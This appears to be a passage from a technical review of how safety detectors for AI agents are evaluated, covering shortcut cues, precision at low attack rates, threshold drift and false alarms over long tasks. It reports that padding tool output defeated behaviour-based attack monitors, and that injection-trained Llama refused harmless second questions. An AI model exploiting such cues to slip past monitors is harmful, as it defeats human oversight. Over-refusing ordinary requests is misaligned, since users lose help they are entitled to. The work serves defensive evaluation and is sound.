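| Can a crude rule that receives only the cue predict the labels? | The dataset offers a shortcut, whether or not any detector uses it |
| Do the detector's decisions follow the cue in existing data? | The detector may use the cue, or something that tends to occur with it |
| Does changing only the cue change the decision? | The detector is sensitive to that edit, which is a fault only if the edit leaves the relevant evidence intact |

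They applied it to two sets of recorded steps from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Each item contains a user's request, the history so far and one proposed tool call, and the detector has to judge the call before the call runs. AgentDojo-Traj has 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, and AgentHarm-Traj has 731 from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless user requests. The labels are safe, controversial and unsafe, and all the results below count controversial steps as unsafe. Mou and colleagues also released a detector called TS-Guard, which they trained on steps from other sources.

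### A rule that flags every step

On AgentHarm-Traj, a rule that calls every step unsafe has an F1 score of 0.836. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of unsafe steps the detector flags, FP is the number of safe steps it flags, and FN is the number of unsafe steps it misses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe steps the detector flags and the share of safe steps it lets through. The counts below follow from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues published.

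| | Flag everything | TS-Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps flagged, of 525 | 525 | 509 | 427 |
| Safe steps flagged, of 206 | 206 | 95 | 37 |
| F1 | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.864 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.754 | 0.817 |

F1 gives no credit for safe steps that a detector correctly lets through, so a detector that flags everything scores 0.836 when 72% of the steps are unsafe. Four of the eight detectors that Mou and colleagues compared scored lower. A detector that flags everything has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5, whatever the dataset. Balanced accuracy also ranks Llama Guard 3 above TS-Guard, which has the higher F1 but flags 46% of the safe steps, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3.

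### Counting steps or interactions

If each interaction counts equally instead of each step, TS-Guard's F1 drops from 0.902 to 0.719 and its balanced accuracy rises from 0.754 to 0.776. The detector's decisions are the same in both calculations.

In AgentHarm-Traj, the 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and the 125 harmless ones average 1.6, so harmful interactions account for 72% of the steps but only 37% of the interactions. TS-Guard's recall is about 97% whether results are weighted by step or by interaction. Weighting by interaction slightly raises the share of harmless cases it lets through, from 54% to about 58%, but lowers F1 because false alarms on harmless cases count for more.

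The F1 of the flag-everything rule falls even further, from 0.836 to 0.535. TS-Guard's lead over it grows from about 0.07 to 0.18, so TS-Guard's lower F1 doesn't mean the detector is worse than it seemed.

The labels are another reason to report both weightings. Every step that serves a harmful request counts as unsafe, even an ordinary web search, so a detector that recognises the request as harmful can get all seven steps right with essentially one judgement. Step weighting suits an office that wants to know how many tool calls a detector will stop, while interaction weighting is better for estimating how many requests the detector will handle correctly.

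### Looking up the tool's name

On AgentDojo-Traj, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a lookup table that uses only the name of the proposed tool. It gives each tool its most common label in training, and gives unknown tools the most common label overall, "safe". It had an F1 of 0.901 in five-fold cross-validation that kept all the steps of an interaction in the same fold but mixed the domains.

The labelling rules help explain this result. A call that serves the attacker's task is labelled unsafe if it changes something, such as by sending an email, and the dataset leaves out the attacker's calls that only read data. Calls to read-only tools are therefore almost always labelled safe. Of the 51 tool names, 40 always have the same label.

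When a whole domain was held out, the lookup's F1 fell to 0.495. Only 211 of the 1,220 steps (17.3%) used a tool that also appeared in another domain. The lookup let the other 1,009 steps through, including all 209 unsafe ones. It flagged 201 of the 211 steps with familiar tools, which gave an F1 of 0.797 but a balanced accuracy of 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

A detector that scores 0.90 on mixed folds of this dataset may therefore have learned little more than a list of tool names. This is a problem for detectors trained on AgentDojo, but less of one for TS-Guard, which had an F1 of 0.862 on the same steps without having been trained on them.

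AgentHarm-Traj also provides some evidence that TS-Guard uses more than the tool call. In 16 cases, the same tool with the same arguments appears in both safe and unsafe contexts, so a detector that used only the call would give both contexts the same score. TS-Guard's average score was 0.922 in the unsafe contexts and 0.413 in the safe ones, and the safe average did not exceed the unsafe average in any of the 16 cases.

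### Decisions that follow a cue

AgentDojo's best-known attack wraps its text in a pair of INFORMATION tags. These tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps in AgentDojo-Traj and of 321 of the 868 safe ones. A step can be safe despite the tags because the label concerns the current action. In the earlier email example, the assistant may have read the stranger's message and then opened the next email.

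Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared how often seven detectors blocked safe steps with and without the tags. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a detector, blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with tags and 0.4% of those without. For the other six, the gap was between 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The gap for Haiku is large, but the tags may not be the cause. The steps with tags also have an attacker's instruction in their history, and their requests and arguments differ from those in the steps without tags.

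Comparing a text detector's flag rates on two different sets of prompts can overstate the effect of a cue. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the commercial detector Lakera Guard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, a gap of 49.4 points. When they removed those words from the same 113 prompts, the detector still flagged 47.7%. The words therefore account for only about 11 points of the gap, and other differences between the two sets must explain the rest. The words had a larger effect on ProtectAI v2, where the gap was 40.1 points and removing them lowered the rate by 30.1 points. The paper says that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50 points, but that range matches the gap between the two sets, not the drop when the words were removed.

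Li and colleagues also varied where a harmless question appears. They put two unrelated questions in one prompt and gave it to Llama 3 before and after StruQ, a form of training against prompt injection. On questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, the trained model refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Injected instructions usually come after the user's request, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes later in a prompt. A user who asks for two things in one message could get only one of them.

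### Edited pairs, a placebo and repeated calls

To test Haiku directly, Demirkiran and Ernstberger chose 64 AgentDojo steps, eight safe and eight unsafe from each of the four domains, all with the tags. They made four edited versions of each step:

- The tags read UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT instead of INFORMATION, with the same text between them.
- A meaningless code replaces the tool's name, while its description and arguments stay the same.
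- Both changes apply.
- Only the spacing of the surrounding JSON changes.

The spacing change is a placebo. It has no bearing on safety, so any effect it has shows how much the detector's verdict changes when only the input's appearance changes slightly.

Repeated calls deal with another problem, which is that a hosted model can give different answers to the same input, even at its least random setting. The researchers sent every version to Haiku three times, for a total of 960 calls. They mixed the versions together so that a gradual change in the service would affect them all alike. The effect of an edit is

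Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p̂ᵢ(edited) − p̂ᵢ(original)]

where p̂ᵢ is the share of the three calls in which Haiku blocked step i. Random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out in this average, whereas a simple count of changed verdicts would include them all.

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. The middle column follows from the published accuracies and differences.

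| Version | Safe steps blocked, of 96 calls | Change in blocking across all steps, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51 | – |
| Tags rewritten | 35 | −8.3 (−15.1 to −2.5) |
| Tool name replaced | 73 | +11.5 (2.7 to 20.6) |
| Both | 46 | −2.6 (−9.0 to 3.0) |
| Placebo | 48 | −1.6 (−6.8 to 2.8) |

Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves changes of −6.8 and +13.0 points, and both ranges still exclude zero. Haiku's accuracy on these steps was 73.4% with the original wording, 81.8% with the rewritten tags and 62.0% with the coded tool names. Changing a benchmark's wording can therefore move a detector's score by about 20 points even when the proposed actions stay the same.

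The tags also have a much smaller effect than the earlier comparison suggested. Blocking rates differed by 74 points between safe steps with and without tags, but rewriting the tags lowered blocking on safe steps by only 17 points. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the rewritten tags still warn of outside content and the attacker's instruction is still there.

GPT-5.6 Luna's blocking barely changed in the same test, by 0.0 points with the rewritten tags and +1.0 with the coded tool names. A compressed copy of TS-Guard, which gives the same answer every time, changed its verdict on three of the 64 steps with rewritten tags. The sensitivity is therefore specific to Haiku with this particular prompt. The researchers had also picked Haiku because it had the largest gap of the seven, so they were likely to find an effect there.

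When Luna was called once on the original input and once on the edited input, its verdicts differed in 6% to 7% of cases. Two calls with identical input disagreed just as often, so without repeated calls, a researcher could have mistaken this noise for sensitivity to the edit.

*ToolRosetta* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether detectors react to the form of a tool call, rewriting each call as Python, a shell command or prose. It matches the placebo to the edit, changing the spacing for prose and adding a neutral wrapper for the two code formats. This is sensible because a large change of format may disturb a detector more than a few extra spaces would. But it runs each detector only once per version and counts changed verdicts, so its results for hosted models depend heavily on the placebo to account for noise.

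### Lengthening a tool's output

The behaviour model that Abbasi and colleagues tested relies mostly on the length of tool results and treats shorter results as a sign of attack. When the average length rises by one standard deviation, the model's estimated odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 6.4. Even the results of harmless steps are short in AgentDrift's attacked traces, so the pattern probably comes from how Llama wrote the traces.

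In every attacked trace of the standard test set, the researchers then added 1,200 characters to the tool result that contained the planted instruction, and they kept the thresholds the same.

| Detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 0.771 | 0.033 |
| Sequence model | 0.682 | 0.000 |
| Step-embedding model | 0.796 | 0.531 |

The combined and sequence models don't read the text of the results, so length must have caused their collapse. The step-embedding model also reads the added text, which may explain some of its smaller drop.

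In AgentDojo, by contrast, traces with a successful attack have slightly longer tool results on average than harmless traces, and padding slightly raised the recall of a combined model trained on AgentDojo traces. An attacker would therefore need to know something about the detector's training data to choose between a longer and a shorter message.

Abbasi and colleagues measured only the detectors' scores and did not test whether the padded attacks would still succeed against an agent. The padding might make them less effective, because *AgentDojo* (2024) found that injections worked best on GPT-4o near the end of a tool's output, and text added after an instruction moves it away from the end. The attacker could put the padding before the instruction instead, but that would need testing too.

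### When a cue is legitimate evidence

A detector may be right to change its verdict when a cue changes, if the cue is evidence of an attack. In *AgentDojo*, the INFORMATION tags are part of the attacker's message, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat them as a sign that the content comes from an untrusted source. The tags are good evidence of the attack that uses them, but an attacker can leave them out, and the benchmark's other three attack templates don't contain them.

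The agent framework can also add markers. One defence in AgentDojo puts special symbols around every tool output and tells the model never to obey instructions between them. These symbols surround harmless and malicious outputs alike, so they can't reveal an attack on their own. But they do show whether an instruction came from the worker or from a stranger's email, and a detector should use that information. So if removing the symbols changes the verdict, the detector might still be working correctly.

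The edit in the Haiku experiment blurs this distinction because it replaces the attacker's tag with one that reads like a framework's warning. Haiku may have raised fewer false alarms because the new tag made the source of the text clearer. No human reviewers checked that the two versions were equivalent. Replacing the tag with a neutral word would better test whether Haiku reacts to the original tag.

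Tool names raise a similar question, because a name like `send_email` is evidence of what a call will do, and a cautious detector could reasonably block a call to a tool with a meaningless name. The experiment also replaced the tool's name with a different code at each step, unlike an office that renames a tool once and uses the new name everywhere. Even so, the extra false alarms are a practical warning for any office whose tools have obscure internal names.

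Whether a detector should react to an instruction planted earlier in the history depends on the detector's purpose. Mou and colleagues found that many detectors flag harmless calls once an injection appears in the history. GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe steps in AgentDojo-Traj but also flagged 540 of the 868 safe ones. Those 540 flags are false alarms if the detector is supposed to judge only the next action, but an office that wants to stop the whole task as soon as an injection appears might consider many of them correct. Relying on the length of a tool's output is much harder to defend, because length has little to do with whether an action is harmful and an attacker can change it.

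## What a detector's score means when attacks are rare

Even a detector that relies on sound evidence can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. This problem is often hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal examples, and no study varied that share. Nobody knows what share of an office assistant's sessions attackers hijack, but it is probably much lower. Abbasi and colleagues therefore calculated their own results for attack rates from 1% to 10%.

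### From attack rate to precision

Suppose an office audits 1,000 finished sessions, 20 of which (2%) attackers have hijacked. The office uses the combined model described earlier, which counts tool calls and adds ten simple features of the agent's behaviour. On the standard AgentDrift test, that model had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. At those rates, the model would flag about 15 of the hijacked sessions (20 × 0.771) and 188 of the harmless ones (980 × 0.192). Its precision would be 0.076, so an analyst would have to read about 12 false alarms for every real attack flagged.

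If π is the share of sessions that attackers have hijacked, the same calculation gives

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

The number of sessions cancels out. The table applies the formula to the combined model at four attack rates.

| Attack rate | Real alarms per 1,000 sessions | False alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 386 | 96 | 80% |
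| 10% | 77 | 173 | 31% |
| 2% | 15 | 188 | 7.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 192 | 0.4% |

The model's AUROC is 0.879 in every row because AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are. On average, a hijacked session scores higher than 87.9% of the harmless ones. With 980 harmless sessions, that leaves about 119 that score higher than the attack.

Catching more attacks would barely improve the model's precision, which at a 2% attack rate would stay below 10% even with perfect recall if the false-positive rate didn't change. For half of its alarms to be real at its current recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 19.2% to about 1.6%. The sequence model catches fewer attacks (68.2%), but its false-positive rate is only 4.5%, so it raises 58 alarms instead of 203 and its precision is 23.8%.

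Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In the paper's example, a small network writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two break-ins each day, and each break-in affects ten records. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and factories suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. No such research existed in computer security at the time.

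Axelsson's attack rate is so low partly because the example counts log records. The unit being counted also matters for agents. Suppose attackers hijack 2% of sessions, sessions average ten tool calls, and each hijacked session contains one harmful call. Then only 0.2% of calls are harmful, so a detector that judges every call needs a much lower false-positive rate to reach the same precision as one that judges whole sessions.

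A detector with low precision can still be informative. In the office example, the combined model misses about five of the 20 attacks, so about 0.6% of the sessions it doesn't flag are hijacked, compared with 7.6% of those it does. An analyst with time to read only 200 sessions would find far more attacks among the flagged sessions than in a random sample. Liu notes, citing *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), that detection rates measured on fixed attacks are upper bounds on the rates against an attacker who adapts to the detector, so the recall behind these figures is optimistic.

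### Hard negatives

Precision also depends on how many of the test's harmless sessions are hard negatives, meaning harmless sessions that resemble attacks. In one of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's examples, a user asks an assistant to summarise an email thread and send the summary to the team. One email asks the reader to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The session is harmless because the audit address belongs to the user's own company, the recipients are colleagues, and every action matches the request. Other examples include a genuine invoice and an IT department's request to change a password.

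The combined model flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of its hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The precision of 0.076 given above comes from a test in which 27% of the harmless traces were hard negatives. That share reflects how the researchers built the dataset, so it isn't an estimate for any particular office. A finance team that pays invoices all day might have more sessions that resemble hard negatives, and so get much lower precision than a marketing team using the same detector at the same threshold.

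The combined model doesn't read the text of emails, so suspicious wording can't explain why it flags so many hard negatives. The hard negatives must also differ from ordinary traces in the tools the agent uses or in features such as the length of results. Some of that difference may come from the language model that generated the traces, so the combined model might not flag real invoices as often.

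Detectors that read text also produce false positives. *StepGuard* examined 307 of them and attributed 43.6% to harmless uses of sensitive tools and 25.7% to suspicious content that the agent had handled safely. *TRACE* (2026) found that most of its false positives came from mistaking security-related words, such as "disarm" and "webshell", for violations. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend reporting separate false-positive rates for ordinary sessions, hard negatives and failed attacks. An office could then weight each rate by how often that kind of session occurs in its own work.

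### Average precision at a chosen attack rate

Precision at one threshold doesn't show whether another threshold would have worked better. Average precision summarises all of them. A tester lowers the threshold step by step from the strictest setting, notes the precision each time the detector catches another attack, and averages the results. The prevalence-weighted version calculates each precision for an attack rate chosen by the tester:

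weighted average precision = Σₖ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) × precisionₖ(π)

Here k numbers the thresholds from strictest to loosest, and precisionₖ(π) comes from the formula above. In an invented test with four attacks and 100 harmless sessions, the calculation looks like this:

| Attack, from highest score to lowest | Harmless sessions that score higher | Recall so far | Precision at a 50% attack rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
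|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 1 | 50% | 98% | 51% |
| Third | 5 | 75% | 94% | 23% |
| Fourth | 20 | 100% | 83% | 9% |
| Average | | | 94% | 46% |

The detector's AUROC is 0.935 whether attacks make up half of all sessions or 2% of them. A single harmless session ranked above the second-ranked attack barely lowers precision at the higher rate, but cuts it almost in half at 2%.

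This measure comes from Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, who worked on problems such as credit card fraud. It gives false alarms more weight when attacks are rarer in use than in the test. For example, if a test has equal numbers of attacked and harmless sessions, but only 2% of sessions in use are assumed to be attacked, each false alarm in the test counts as 49.

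A tester could instead discard attacks at random until 2% of the sessions contain one. With Abbasi and colleagues' 825 harmless traces, that would leave about 17 of their 831 attacks, and the result would depend heavily on which 17. An earlier version of their study discarded attacks, and its 95% interval for the combined model was about two and a half times as wide as in the later version.

At a 2% attack rate, the combined model has a weighted average precision of 0.232 and the sequence model 0.382, while random scores would give about 0.02. Detectors can rank differently on this measure than on AUROC. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the simple behaviour model (0.856 against 0.830) but a lower weighted average precision at 2% (0.089 against 0.152). AUROC counts mistakes equally anywhere in the ranking, whereas weighted average precision depends mostly on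 the sessions with the highest scores. AlignmentCheck evidently gives very high scores to too many harmless sessions.

Siblini and colleagues recommend choosing a reference rate that suits the intended use. With a reference rate of 50%, their measures ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary average precision on four datasets where the class of interest was very rare. The weighting assumes that only the proportion of attacks changes. It doesn't correct for a different mix of hard negatives, or for new tools that change the scores.

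### Why thresholds don't carry over

If a new domain raises every score by a similar amount, the ranking of traces stays the same, but a fixed threshold flags more of the harmless ones. Something like this happened to Abbasi and colleagues' step-embedding model, which still ranked traces well in every domain held out of training. Harmless traces scored higher than in training by an average of 5.2 log-odds points in the medical domain, 5.8 in coding and 7.4 on the web. On the standard test, the false-positive rate was 0.1%, which implies a precision of about 94% at a 2% attack rate. With the false-positive rates measured in these three domains and the same attack rate, precision could be no higher than 31% in medicine, 29% in coding and 16% on the web, even if the model caught every attack.

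AlignmentCheck has a similar problem. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, it ranks AgentDojo traces well (AUROC 0.930), but its standard decision rule flags so many harmless traces that its precision would be only 0.096 if 2% of traces were attacks. With the commercial model Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision would be 0.320.

The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.591, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 harmless traces. Some of those alarms were cases where Claude refused to answer and the software counted the refusal as an alarm. Leaving the refusals out lowers the false-positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. On AgentDrift, however, precision with Claude would be 0.054, slightly worse than the 0.073 with Llama. A buyer who had tested the Claude version only on AgentDojo would expect about one alarm in three to be real, but the actual share might be one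 in nineteen.

### Recalibrating on local traffic

An office can adjust the threshold without knowing which of its sessions are attacks. It runs the detector on recent sessions and chooses the threshold that flags the same share as in the original test. If the detector flagged 6% in that test, the office sets the threshold so that 12 of 200 local sessions score above it.

Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled traces from each held-out domain. Recalibration lowered the combined model's false-positive rate on those domains from 50–72% to 22–31%, not far above the 19% on the standard test. An analyst could again roughly predict how many alarms they would have to read.

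Recalibration can't fix a poor ranking of sessions, though. After the same adjustment, the sequence model would catch only 12% to 27% of attacks in new domains at a 2% attack rate, compared with 68% on the standard test. Its ranking was much worse in the new domains, so even with the right number of alarms, many went to the wrong sessions. The researchers added the 2% analysis after seeing related results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

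Matching the alarm rate also works poorly if attackers have hijacked many of the local sessions, because it raises the threshold to keep the number of alarms down when the office needs more of them. Small samples also make strict thresholds unreliable. With 200 sessions, a threshold meant to flag 1% depends on the two highest scores. To learn the precision of its alarms, the office would still have to investigate some of them and record which were real.

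### False alarms over long tasks

A detector with a low false-positive rate per tool output can still interrupt many long tasks. If false alarms were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs would stop about 15% of tasks with 16 calls (about the average in ToolHazard-Bench) and 63% of tasks with 100 calls, by the same calculation as in the earlier ten-email example. But false alarms within a task are not independent, because the outputs often come from the same tools and concern the same subject. A detector that wrongly flags one password confirmation will probably flag the next one too, so false alarms tend to cluster in some tasks.

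Liu's AgentDojo results show how much detectors can vary in how tightly their false alarms cluster within tasks. ProtectAI v2, PIGuard and Prompt Guard 1 each flagged about 30% of the same 339 harmless outputs, but they would have stopped 69%, 60% and 54% of the same 97 tasks, respectively. Prompt Guard 1 would have stopped the fewest tasks even though it had the highest false-positive rate per output. At a similar false-positive rate, more clustering means fewer stopped tasks, but it is worse for the tasks affected because running them again will probably trigger the same alarms.

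A drop in false alarms can also be smaller when counted by task than by call, because a task with three false alarms still has one after a reviewer clears two. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second model reviewed 73 harmless calls that the first stage had flagged and cleared 23 of them. The share of harmless calls with an alarm fell by 8.4 percentage points, but the share of harmless tasks with one fell by only 3.9 points, with an interval from 0 to 9.2.

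How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the framework does next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, it had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Anthropic says even this rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. Instead, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way to continue. The framework escalates to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

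If false alarms were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all trigger one about once in 16 million times. The true rate must be higher, because an agent's second attempt usually resembles its first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms.
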